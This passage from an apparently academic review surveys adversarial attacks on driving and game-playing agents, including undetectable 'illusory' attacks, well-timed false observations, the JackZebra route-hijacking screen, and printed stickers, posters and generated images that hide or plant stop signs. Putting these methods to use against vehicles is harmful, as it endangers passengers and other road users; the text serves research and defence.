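When nobody attacks, the first policy earns 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary can always show it a state in which the wrong action looks right. To keep the full 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent has to stay whatever it sees, since either state may appear as state 1. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from state 1 because it never leaves, whereas one that tosses a coin earns 50 there. No policy therefore achieves the best figure in all three columns.

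The coin-tosser is safe because it ignores its observations. A car that ignored signs would likewise be perfectly robust against sign attacks, but it would drive badly. Zhang and colleagues also proved a general result that the loss under attack is at most a constant times the largest change that a permitted false observation can make to the policy's action probabilities. At γ = 0.99, with rewards of at most 1, that constant is about 19,800. No policy in the toy world can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if a false observation changes the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. A stop sign is supposed to change the car's actions almost completely, so the bound is uninformative for an attack that hides one.

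Zhang and colleagues' 2020 proof covered only policies without memory. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, showed that even among policies that use the full history of observations, there may be none that is best from every starting state. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that found policies with the best expected return when the designer knows how likely each starting state is. Kaplowitz and colleagues also gave a method for computing a strategy for each side such that neither can gain more than a small margin by switching.

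They tried it on 12 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The agent's value was 0.857 with no attacker, 0.759 when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered about three-fifths of the loss. Memory doesn't always help the defender, though. In a smaller game, giving it to both sides cut the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. On their randomly generated games, every two extra steps multiplied the method's computing time by 20 to 30.

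Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. They proved that if no permitted false observation changes which action is best, the best ordinary policy is also the best policy under attack. Exceptions occur only near states where two actions tie or where values jump, and they argue that such states are rare in complex tasks when the attacker can make only small changes.

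This is good news for a car facing slight pixel noise, but hiding a stop sign violates the condition outright, because the best action is to stop if there is a sign and often to drive on if there isn't. The rarity of exceptions doesn't help much either, since an attacker who picks the place and time will target them.

### What no policy can tell apart

Memory helps only if the attack leaves some trace in what the car has observed. Let h be the car's whole history at a junction, meaning every observation and action so far. A policy with perfect memory picks its action from h:

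a(t) = π(h).

Suppose h is the same whether someone has hidden a stop sign at this junction or the junction never had one. Then the policy chooses the same action in both cases, or chooses each action with the same probability if it randomises. A car that drives straight through unsigned junctions will therefore drive straight through this one, however well trained its policy is.

Probability theory gives the same answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sign is hidden, after seeing h, are the earlier odds multiplied by

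(probability of h if a sign is hidden) ÷ (probability of h if there is no sign).

If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the observations don't help distinguish the two cases. The only remedies are extra information that makes the histories differ, such as a map that records the sign, the back of another sign on the crossing road, or a report from a car that passed yesterday, and caution, which means driving in a way that would be acceptable in both cases.

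The limit applies only when the histories match, and often they don't. If the car detects a stop sign at 40 metres and then loses it, the earlier detection is still in its history and is a strong clue. In the grid with traps, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a policy with only eight internal memory states almost cancelled out an attack that ruined the memoryless policy. On a road, the attacker therefore does best to cover the sign before the car can see it, and to deal with any "stop ahead" sign as well.

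*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a defender that tracks the set of all states consistent with its history. At a junction where the car sees no sign, that set would contain both "hidden sign" and "no sign". A car that always prepared for the worst state in the set would slow down at every such junction, which is safe but may be intolerable in traffic. How much caution is reasonable depends on how likely it is that a sign is hidden.

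### When to slow down

Let q be the chance that a sign is hidden at this junction, given everything the car knows. Let p be the chance of a crash if the car misses a hidden sign, L the cost of a crash, and c the cost of slowing down, in the same units. A car that doesn't slow has an expected loss of q × p × L, because a crash requires both a hidden sign and cross traffic at the wrong moment. A car that slows pays c for certain and, in the simplest case, avoids the crash. It should therefore slow down if

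q × p × L > c.

With p = 0.02, L = 10,000 and c = 1, the expected loss from driving on is 0.2 if q = 0.001. This is less than c, so the car should keep going. If q = 0.1, the expected loss is 20 and the car should slow down. The break-even point is q = c ÷ (p × L) = 0.005, or one junction in 200. If slowing prevents only half of the crashes, the break-even point doubles to one in 100.

The rule also shows where caution is worth the most. On the closed road in the earlier example, p is 0.6, and the break-even point falls to about one in 6,000. A car loses little by slowing down on a strangely empty road, and doing so removes most of what the planning attacker hoped to gain. Once the crash probability at the last warning drops below 0.04, the attacker would do better to go back to hiding stop signs.

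The probability q is hard to estimate. The car can estimate how often signs go missing by accident, but an attacker can raise q at one junction without noticeably changing the average. If the car assumes q is 0.001 when it is really 0.1, it drives on and has an expected loss of 20 each time, when slowing down would have limited the loss to 1. A car that knew q exactly would never have an expected loss above c, so under this rule the attacker gains mainly from the car's ignorance of q. The attacker can also exploit caution by faking evidence of tampering at many harmless junctions. A fleet of cautious cars would slow down at all of them and lose c each time, which might well satisfy an attacker who wants to make the cars a nuisance.

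### Harm against detectability

If a car slows down or calls for help when its observations look odd, an attacker has a reason to keep them looking normal. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) studied such attackers. The researchers measured how far an attack distorts the victim's observations and actions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two sources of data can be told apart. The attacker minimises the victim's reward while keeping the divergence below a limit ε. If the divergence is zero, no test can detect the attack better than guessing, and the researchers call it a perfect illusory attack.

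They give a one-step example in which the world starts in state A one time in three and in state B two times in three. The victim sees the state and picks an action, with an expected reward of 1 if there is no attack. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees A two-thirds of the time and can notice the change over many rounds. The perfect illusory attack lies every time the state is A and half the time when it is B. The victim then sees A one time in three, as it would without an attack, so it can't detect the lies. Its expected reward is 1/6, slightly more than when the attacker always lies.

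Suppose one junction in three has a stop sign. The undetectable attacker hides all of the real signs and makes false ones appear at half of the other junctions, so the car counts as many signs as before. An attacker who can only hide signs cannot keep the count the same, but the fall may be hard to notice. If the attacker hides one sign in ten, the share of junctions with a visible sign drops from 33.3% to 30%, and a car would have to pass about 800 junctions before the shortfall reached twice the typical chance variation. A fleet that pools its data would reach that point much sooner. However, the attacker may need to hide only one sign, which neither a single car nor a fleet would notice by counting.

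Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested learned attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The victims' anomaly detector, which raised a false alarm in 3% of normal runs, caught conventional attacks almost every time but rarely caught illusory ones. Conventional attacks did more damage when detection was ignored, but illusory attacks did best when the researchers counted detected attacks as worth nothing. Ten human volunteers watched videos of two of the tasks. They easily spotted the conventional attacks, but judged the illusory attacks normal about as often as the unattacked runs. The human sample was very small, and the scoring assumes that the victim can do something safe once it detects an attack.

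The attacker in these experiments rewrites everything the victim observes and knows how the simulated world behaves. Someone at a roadside has no such control, but may not need it. Junctions without a stop sign are common, so if someone removes a sign, a car that has never seen it and has no map of it observes nothing unusual. For a single junction, crude obstruction can come close to a perfect illusory attack without extra effort. Removing the sign leaves less to notice than covering it, since a bag on a pole looks odd and may give the attack away.

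### Where real roads depart from the model

Some of the assumptions make the attacker too strong. The adversary in a state-adversarial MDP sees the true state and chooses a new observation at every step, perhaps 20 times a second. A roadside attacker acts a few times, usually before the car arrives, and knows only roughly where the traffic will be. The values of 0.6 and 0.02 in the example would be guesses, and an attacker who guesses wrong may waste both acts. Learning the best attack by trial and error is also far harder on a road than in a simulator, because each attempt needs a passing car and risks attracting attention, and the manufacturer's next software update may make the results useless.

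Other assumptions make the attacker too weak. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 analysis assumes an adversary who has no memory and always responds to the same state in the same way, and it leaves other kinds to later work. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who remembers how the car behaved at the last junction, although Kaplowitz and colleagues cover such attackers in small games. The permitted set B(s) usually contains only observations that differ from the truth by at most ε in each number. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning* explicitly excludes changes of meaning that exceed this limit, such as hiding a sign. Its defender also knows ε, or an upper bound on it, while it learns, whereas a car on the road has no information about how many signs an attacker may hide.

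B(s) also limits each step separately, whereas a roadside attacker has a total budget of signs for the whole drive. The attacker's planning problem can account for this budget if the state includes how many more signs the attacker can hide, as in the table for the closed road. It is harder to represent that a covered sign stays covered, for later cars as well as the intended target.

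## Simulation experiments: misleading a driving agent over many steps

An attacker who solved the planning problem exactly would know when to interfere and what to show. An exact solution requires listing every state of the road, which nobody can do for a real one, so researchers use shortcuts or train an attacking program by trial and error. They began with video games, where the program can practise thousands of times at no risk.

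### When to attack and where to lead

Early attacks on game-playing policies altered every image. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) argued that many of these alterations achieve nothing. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away but loses the point when the ball reaches the paddle.

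They used the policy itself to find the moments that matter. If π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, its preference in that state is

c(s) = the largest π(s, a) − the smallest π(s, a).

The attacker interferes only when the car's preference, c(s), reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a car that has just seen a stop sign brakes with probability 0.97, coasts with probability 0.02 and accelerates with probability 0.01. Its preference is 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96. On an empty straight road the three probabilities might be 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34, which gives a preference of 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would attack at the sign but not on the straight road.

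At each chosen time step, the attack changed the image slightly to make the policy take its least preferred action. In five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the time steps reduced the score as much, on average, as attacking all of them.

Lin and colleagues' "enchanting" attack is meant to lure the agent into a particular state rather than lower its score. A model trained on recorded play predicts the screen that a sequence of moves would produce, and a planner searches for the sequence whose predicted final screen is closest to the target. The attacker alters the current image to make the agent play the first move of that sequence, then plans again from the actual result, so one failed step need not ruin the attack.

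The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games, over distances of up to about 40 steps. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the prediction model was less accurate. Other traffic would cause the same difficulty on a road. The targets were also fairly easy to reach, because Lin and colleagues generated them by playing random moves from the starting state. This ensured that every target was reachable, but not that an attacker would particularly want to reach it.

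Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the preference formula considers only the current step, and that luring depends on long-range predictions that are hard to get right. In the closed-road example, a well-trained car reacts firmly to both a detour sign and a stop sign, so the formula would rate them about equally, although only the detour sign keeps the car away from serious danger. Their attacker predicts a few steps ahead, compares the wrong actions it could induce, and interferes only if one of them would do enough damage. In the racing simulator TORCS, where damage meant distance from the centre of the road, altering a single step was enough. However, this attacker could aim for any action at that step, whereas hiding a sign can only produce whatever the car does without it.

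An attacker may also want the victim to pursue a different goal for as long as the attack lasts. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) gives the example of a delivery vehicle that brings its goods to the attacker's property. The researchers tested the idea on eight Pong policies trained to win. They kept each policy fixed and trained only an attacking network, which added a change to every image and was rewarded when the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. This is the planning problem of the previous section, with a neural network as the planner.

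Without an attack, the victim policies hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they did as well at this new task as policies trained for it from scratch. The attacker needed access to the victim's internals during training and control of its input images throughout play. The changes to the images were faintly visible, but not enough to bother a human player.

### A billboard, a fixed object and three well-timed lies

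Simulator experiments come closer to real driving, and in some of them the attacker does not alter the vehicle's data stream directly. *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) simulated a digital billboard that uses a camera to estimate the position and angle of an approaching car, then shows an image designed to produce the steering angle the attacker wants at that position. The target was a network that had learned from human driving in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator. Its designers had trained it to recover from disturbances. The attacker had full access to the network.

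In one scenario, a sequence of images made a car driving straight ahead move onto the wrong side of the road. The same sequence also worked in heavy rain with other traffic, and the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. In the other scenario, a car that should have turned right drove straight towards the billboard. A single unchanging image was enough to cause this, but not to mislead the car in the first scenario. Patel and colleagues reported these as demonstrations and gave no success rate, so the attack is possible in the simulator, but how often it would work is unknown.

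A fixed object can also affect a driving agent over many steps. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, placed a patterned rectangle beside the track in CarRacing, a simple top-down driving game, to steer the car to a chosen place within 25 steps. To design the pattern, they trained a model of how the scene changes after each action, then used it to calculate how changing the pattern would affect the car's whole path. The attacker had full knowledge of the driving policy but could not directly alter its input images, and the pattern stayed the same throughout the drive.

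The researchers measured the reward the car collected over the 25 steps. The designed pattern reduced it by 18% on a straight stretch and by 32% on each of two bends. Random patterns reduced it by 11% on the right-hand bend and not at all in the other two cases. The car ended up roughly where the attack was meant to send it, but not facing the intended way. On the straight stretch, it went only partly off the road, although the attack was meant to take it completely off. The effect weakened when the researchers moved the object partly out of view. A longer window of 30 steps also worked less well, because the car had passed the object before the end.

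*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group behind *Sharpening the Spear*, studied the timing of attacks. The researchers trained an attacking program against a car turning left across traffic at a junction without signals, in the traffic simulator SUMO. The car's policy controlled only acceleration and braking. It received no images, only a list of numbers giving the car's speed and direction and the positions and movements of the six nearest vehicles. At each step, the attacker saw this list, the action the car was about to take and the number of attacks it had left. It then decided whether to falsify the numbers and which action to try to make the car take. The attacker earned a reward only for collisions.

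The table shows results for one version of the attack against four policies, each named after its training algorithm. Each policy was tested on 100 drives of up to 30 steps.

| Victim policy | Collisions with no attack | Collisions with timed attacks (average number) | Collisions with attacks at every step (average number) | Collisions with random false data (average number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
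| PPO | 10% | 96% (2.5) | 98% (17.4) | 46% (25.8) |
| SAC | 0% | 88% (2.7) | 94% (20.1) | 47% (24.6) |
| TD3 | 20% | 94% (2.0) | 100% (17.4) | 76% (22.2) |
| FNI-RL, designed for safety | 2% | 94% (2.8) | 100% (16.7) | 49% (23.9) |

Two or three well-timed attacks caused nearly as many collisions as an attack at every step, and far more than about 25 random attacks did. In lighter traffic, where there was less to hit, the collision rate for the timed attacks fell to between 64% and 84%.

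In the experiment, a falsified observation didn't always produce the intended action, so the attacker sometimes had to try again. The collision rate rose when the researchers allowed more attempts during testing, and they attributed this to the attacker making up for earlier failures.

*Less is More* calls its attack black-box, but it computes the false numbers with two standard methods that normally require the gradients of the model under attack, so a real attacker would need the policy or a good copy of it. The simulation also has no road signs; the attacker falsified data about other vehicles, which nobody can do by covering a stop sign. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* uses a similar attacker that plans over many steps to train policies that resist attack.

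### When the rest of the car overrules the network

The network in the billboard study produced steering and speed commands directly. Many newer research agents instead plan a path for a controller to follow, and some also have rules that can override the network. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks still work against agents with these extra parts. They placed fixed patches in CARLA and ran the original code of three published agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails.

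Patches designed to make the car stop worked on all three agents. Patches designed to steer TCP and NEAT did not, even though they changed the network's planned direction. Both agents compare the network's plan with the next target point on their satellite-navigation route and steer towards that point if the plan is too far off. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT still followed its normal path without the rule, probably because of its controller. Wong and colleagues estimate that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town they used.

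*Off the Rails* found a similar imbalance with printed patches and newer planners. On one recorded drive, the patches led to plans with frontal collisions but none that left the road or went the wrong way. Making a car stop or hit something ahead therefore seems easier than sending it off course, at least with a patch that cannot change in response to the car.

### JackZebra: steering by watching the victim

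*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest example of an iterative adversary on simulated roads. In its system, JackZebra, the attacker's car drives in front of the victim vehicle with a screen on its back and a rear-facing camera. The attacker aims to lead the victim vehicle to a destination of the attacker's choice while that vehicle continues to drive normally. The paper gives the example of a robotaxi passenger in an unfamiliar city who does not notice the change of route.

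Before the drive, the attacker designs a small set of images, each of which makes the victim's driving model steer a certain amount in one direction. To make the images robust, the attacker repeatedly searches for changes to the background and other sensor readings that weaken an image, then adjusts the image to withstand them.

During the drive, the attacker's car uses feedback control to steer the victim through the victim's camera. JackZebra estimates the victim's heading and its distance from the attacker's route. It calculates the steering correction that would bring the victim back to that route, shows the image that best matches that correction, and observes the result. If the victim does not turn enough, the next image has a stronger steering effect.

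In one simulated drive, the victim's route turned left at a junction and the attacker's went straight on. As the two cars approached the junction, the victim began to drift left. JackZebra switched to an image that steered the victim right, and the victim went straight. The screen then returned to a neutral image that kept the victim in its lane. The attacker did not need to know the victim's planned route, because the drift was visible from the car in front.

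The researchers tested 39 hijacking routes in CARLA, each with one to three junctions where the victim had to leave its own route. A hijack counted as successful if the victim came within about six metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit. The victims were SimLingo, a vision-language model trained to drive, and a version of TCP. JackZebra hijacked 34 of the 39 routes against each victim.

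| Junctions on the route | SimLingo hijacked | TCP hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Success falls as the route gets longer, since the victim keeps trying to return to its own route and the attacker has to mislead it again at every junction. If every junction were equally hard, 10 successes in 13 drives over three junctions would mean a success rate of about 92% per junction, and about 42% over ten junctions. This estimate is rough because it comes from few drives, and some of the failures had little to do with the victim's resistance. In some drives the simulator crashed, and in others a traffic light or a narrow road kept the attacker's car from staying in front.

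Sun and colleagues also tested one hijacking route in 14 weather and light conditions, and the victim followed the whole route in 11 of them. Heavy rain blurred the image in two of the failures, and a low sun reflecting off the attacker's car changed its colours in the third. A filter that smooths suspicious patches in the camera image reduced successful hijacks of TCP on one-junction routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. Four of the five failed hijacks ended in the last 1 or 2% of the route, so the filter mostly stopped the victim from reaching the exact destination.

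### What the attacker had to know

In the main tests, the attacker had the victim's driving model or one that behaved like it. The researchers suggest that an attacker could infer much about a car's driving model from the car's make and public information, but commercial car software is closed.

The transfer test relaxes this assumption only a little. The researchers designed images on one version of TCP and tried them on two others, over four routes. One of the two followed the whole hijacking route every time, and the other, which had extra training, followed between 79% and 100% of each route. All three versions share the same type of image-processing network, so the test resembles an attack on a car after a software update more than an attack on an unknown make. It doesn't show that images designed on TCP would steer a commercial car.

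A smaller physical test used a toy-sized car, which drove indoors behind another small car carrying a phone screen. A version of TCP on a nearby computer steered the rear car. With no attack, its average steering angle was within 1.4 degrees of straight ahead. In one room, the "left" image produced an average angle of 20.5 degrees to the left, and the "right" image 13.1 degrees to the right. In a second room, the "right" image produced 10 degrees. The images worked when a real camera filmed a real screen. But the screen showed a preset sequence, so the test did not include the feedback that makes JackZebra different from earlier attacks, and the evidence for the full system comes from simulation.

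The simulation results do not include drives in which the attacker's car took the same route with a blank screen. A driving policy that has learned to follow traffic might sometimes follow the car in front without any image, and such drives would show how often. The case in which the victim drifted left and then corrected and the steering angles of the small car both suggest that the images mattered, but we cannot tell from either how many of the 34 hijacks would have failed without them.

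It is also unclear why JackZebra could divert TCP when Wong and colleagues' patches could not. JackZebra's images change during the drive, and its hijacks happened at junctions, where more than one direction is physically possible. The studies also used different versions of the simulator, and perhaps versions of TCP whose navigation rule behaves differently. Neither tested the other's attack, so the difference could come from feedback or from the software. The answer matters for defence because the navigation rule takes little compute and needs no change to the network.

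### Stop signs in the simulators

JackZebra does not interfere with signs. At a stop sign or a red light, the attacker's car stops as the law requires and turns off its screen, and the victim goes back to driving by its own policy. The victim still broke the rule at two of the five stop signs on the routes, because it stopped behind the attacker's car but did not stop again at the line. With no attack, it obeyed all five.

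A few simulations involve signs. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) altered the surface of a stop sign in CARLA and found that automatic braking started later. This was a single attack on one sign, with no plan for later steps. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) is closer to obstruction because it adds snow-like cover to pictures of signs step by step until a classifier misreads them. However, these steps are only part of creating the attack, and the experiment does not include a car that drives on to another sign.

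The most informative of these studies, *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), tested a false stop sign, again on SimLingo. It removed the real stop sign from a junction in CARLA and added simulated pedestrians whose clothes had a pattern that a detector might mistake for one. When two pedestrians each wore half of the pattern and walked along with the car, the car made a full stop for the supposed sign in 5 of 10 runs, but it never did when they stood still.

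The researchers concluded that a false signal has to persist to change what the car does, and the difference between 5 and 0 supports this. The evidence that the designed pattern matters is weaker. Walking pedestrians stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs when an ordinary picture of a flower replaced the pattern, and in 1 of 10 when they wore plain clothes. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

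For this experiment, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues needed an agent that stops fully at a stop sign and drives on when there is none. Of the 27 agents they looked through from a driving competition, only SimLingo did this. They suggest the reason may be that the competition deducts few points for running a stop sign. Most of these agents are unsuitable for testing a hiding attack, because the attack would appear to have no effect on an agent that already ignores stop signs.

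SimLingo does respond when the stop sign is removed. In 20 runs with no sign and one ordinarily dressed pedestrian at the junction, it never made a full stop for a supposed stop sign. In runs with neither a sign nor pedestrians, its text output still mentioned stop signs about six times per run, which the researchers interpret as general caution near junctions. The junction's layout therefore seems to have been enough to prompt mentions of a sign, but not a full stop. These runs come close to directly testing the effect of hiding a sign, although the researchers were not studying that and did not send cross traffic through the junction to see whether the car would crash.

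### From altered images to hidden signs

Timing probably carries over best from games to driving. In both, a few moments account for most of the damage, so an attacker who can identify them needs to act only a few times. An attacker who hides signs would still need a different measure from Lin and colleagues' formula. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign behind a queue of stopped vehicles. The car's policy strongly favours braking, so c(s) is high, but hiding the sign achieves nothing because the car would brake for the queue anyway. This attacker needs to estimate how the car's behaviour would differ with and without the sign in otherwise identical traffic, and what would probably happen afterwards.

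Hiding a sign also has the advantage that the sign stays covered without further effort, whereas the billboard and JackZebra have to keep producing the right image as the car moves, and the walking pedestrians had to stay in view. The fixed object in CarRacing shows that an unchanging alteration can have planned effects many steps later, although its designers knew the whole policy and could choose the pattern freely. Hiding a sign involves no pattern, so it avoids the problem of transfer.

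JackZebra's use of feedback applies only partly to hiding signs. JackZebra can correct a drift within about a second because its images push the victim left or right by different amounts. A sign is either hidden or not, and what the attacker learns at one junction can only help in choosing the next sign. Because hiding signs allows so few corrections, JackZebra's 34 successes in 39 are weak evidence of how often it would work.

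Diverting the car is the most doubtful step. The simulated cars take their route from target points that the simulator supplies, so hiding a direction sign or a detour sign would probably not change where they go. JackZebra succeeded by acting directly on the steering, against the planned route. Hiding signs alone could divert a car only if it chose its route partly by reading them, or if the sign were the only warning of a closure missing from the car's map.

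None of these studies measures what happens to a vehicle when an attacker chooses several signs to hide along its route. A simulator could test this without much expense. Researchers could let an attacker remove a fixed number of signs from the route of an agent that obeys them, and compare the results when the signs are chosen by planning ahead, at random, or for their immediate effect. They could then repeat the drives with an attacker who can revise the choice after each junction, and with a car that has a map or remembers signs. If planned removal caused no more crashes than random removal, the long-term strategy in the theory would matter little in practice, and ordinary precautions against missing signs might be enough.

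## Physical experiments: hidden, altered and planted signs

Researchers can delete a sign or alter an image exactly in a simulator, but on a road, printing, weather and the camera's movement all change a designed pattern before it reaches the car's software. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether a pattern could still work after these changes. Their dispute is useful for interpreting later results because both sides had sound data and disagreed mainly about what the tests had measured.

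### One pattern for many views

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed black and white stickers that made a classifier classify a real stop sign as a speed limit sign. These are the stickers credited to Evtimov and colleagues in the comparison of threat models, because an earlier version of the paper listed Evtimov first.

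As a car approaches, the sign grows, tilts and shifts in the image, so a pattern calculated from one photograph rarely works on the next. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for a single pattern δ that worked on average over many pictures of the sign. In simplified form, they looked for the δ that minimises

(the average over all pictures i of J(f(x(i) + T(i, δ)), z)) + λ × (the size of δ).

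Here x(i) is one picture, and T(i, δ) is the pattern after scaling and tilting it to lie on the sign in that picture. The classifier is f, and J is a penalty that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the attacker's target z, such as "45 mph". The number λ sets how heavily a larger change is penalized. The pictures included real photographs from different distances and angles, and copies whose brightness and framing the researchers varied by computer.

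Averaging over photographs taken at several distances can change which pattern a search picks. Suppose, as a made-up example, that pattern A cuts the classifier's probability of "stop" to 1% at 10 metres but leaves it at 90% at 15 metres and 95% at 20. Pattern B cuts it to 30%, 35% and 40% at the same distances. A search that uses only the 10-metre photograph picks A, but one that averages over all three picks B, because its average is 35% against 62% for A. B is weaker at 10 metres but keeps the probability of "stop" below 50% at all three distances.

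The researchers tested the stickers on two classifiers that they had trained themselves, with full knowledge of both. In stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between about 1.5 and 12 metres away. A classifier for American signs labelled the sign "45 mph speed limit" in all 15 photographs with one set of stickers, and in 10 with another set shaped to look like graffiti. A classifier trained mostly on German signs labelled it "speed limit 80" in 12 of 15 with stickers designed for that classifier. The researchers then filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The stickers produced the intended label in 84.8% of these frames on one classifier and 87.5% on the other.

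The attack succeeded in every position in the stationary test, but some margins were narrow. In one position, the classifier assigned a probability of 37% to the speed limit sign and 31% to the stop sign. The researchers also compared the altered sign with a clean one, which does not separate the effect of the stickers' design from the effect of covering part of the sign. Arbitrary stickers might also cause errors, but they would be unlikely to consistently produce the attacker's chosen answer.

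The experiment's weak point was that someone cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it before classification. With looser automatic crops, one classifier gave the intended wrong answer for about 70% of images and a wrong answer of any kind for 90%. For the other classifier, the figures were about 60% and 100%.

### The same signs in front of a detector

A car's detector has to find signs in an uncropped street scene. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers published videos instead of detection rates and considered the effect too strong to need a statistical test.

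They argued that close cropping had removed most of the changes in size and slant that the stickers were supposed to withstand. A detector draws a box around a sign, and the box is never exact. It shifts from image to image, so the pattern's position relative to the box keeps changing. A detector also uses the sign's surroundings, which a crop removes. Resolution may matter as well, because the classifiers had worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where a few altered pixels have a large effect.

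The result may also reflect poor transfer between models. Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for two small classifiers, not for YOLO. A pattern can fail on a model it was not designed for, even if that model is just as easy to fool with a pattern made for it. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical sign that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

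### Detectors fall too, at a price

Two months later, the same group produced such a sign. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed approaches to stop signs and used 12 of the videos to design patterns to fool the Faster R-CNN detector. A tiny change could hide the sign in a single image, but to hide it throughout an approach, they had to alter the whole face of the sign heavily.

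They printed three patterns and fixed them to a real sign. At medium and close range, the detector usually still found the sign with either of the two milder patterns on it. The most extreme pattern hid the sign much better, but only against some backgrounds. Against trees, the detector found the sign with the lighter of two printed versions of this pattern in 1 of 35 images, compared with 29 of 35 for an ordinary stop sign nearby. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 22 of 65 images and the ordinary one in 20 of 61, so the pattern had no visible effect where the detector already missed most stop signs. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed, and the researchers suspected that a detector's search for boxes gives it some natural protection.

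Stickers eventually worked against a detector. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) found that their first patterns failed when the sign moved to a different part of the image. They therefore also varied the sign's position and rotation while searching for a pattern, and aimed to lower the highest "stop sign" probability anywhere in the scene. They designed the patterns on YOLO v2, then tested whether they also worked on Faster R-CNN.

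| Alteration | Detector | Images with the sign missed, indoors | Images with the sign missed, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Two stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster over the whole sign | Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These results settled the original question by showing that a printed pattern can hide a stop sign from a detector. They also support much of what Lu and colleagues had said about how difficult this is. The attacks succeeded less often outdoors than indoors, less often with stickers than with a full poster, and least often when stickers were tested outdoors on a detector they were not designed for. The success rates include any images in which the detector would have missed an unaltered sign.

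The short filming distance is a more serious limit. Filming began about 9 metres from the sign, but a car at 30 mph needs 15 metres to stop, even when braking hard. At 20 mph it needs about 7 metres, so the result is somewhat relevant to slow traffic. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the attack would work on a moving vehicle or a complete driving system.

The same paper reported an early appearing attack, in which stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs. It detected them in 25% to 79% of images from within about 3 metres, depending on the video. The researchers called this result preliminary.

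### Signs from an image generator

Patterns built pixel by pixel tend to look like coloured noise and to work best on the model used to design them. DiffSign, from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, is an appearing attack that partly avoids both problems. It uses a text-to-image model, which turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. DiffSign adjusts the starting noise and part of the guidance until a detector reports the target sign. A separate model checks that the picture still matches a description of something harmless. The search is therefore limited to pictures the generator can plausibly produce, such as artwork with a panda in it, rather than arbitrary pixel values.

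The researchers printed the results as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them outdoors from several angles, at distances from 30 metres to close up. The table gives the share of images in which YOLO v5, the detector used in the design, reported the false sign.

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

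The false stop sign also transferred well to other detectors, fooling six of them in 64% to 100% of images taken straight on in sunny weather. It did worst on YOLO v4, which detected the sign in every image within 10 metres but in only 17% between 25 and 30 metres. In a separate comparison, the researchers digitally pasted several attacks into 1,000 street and indoor scenes. An earlier pixel-based attack fooled the detector it was designed against 98.6% of the time, but fooled none of the seven others more than about 20% of the time. DiffSign fooled the same eight detectors 42% to 100% of the time.

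The researchers say they do not know why their pictures transfer so well, but one of their experiments suggests a partial answer. They removed one feature at a time from the description of a stop sign and measured how often a detector and human volunteers still recognised the resulting picture as a stop sign.

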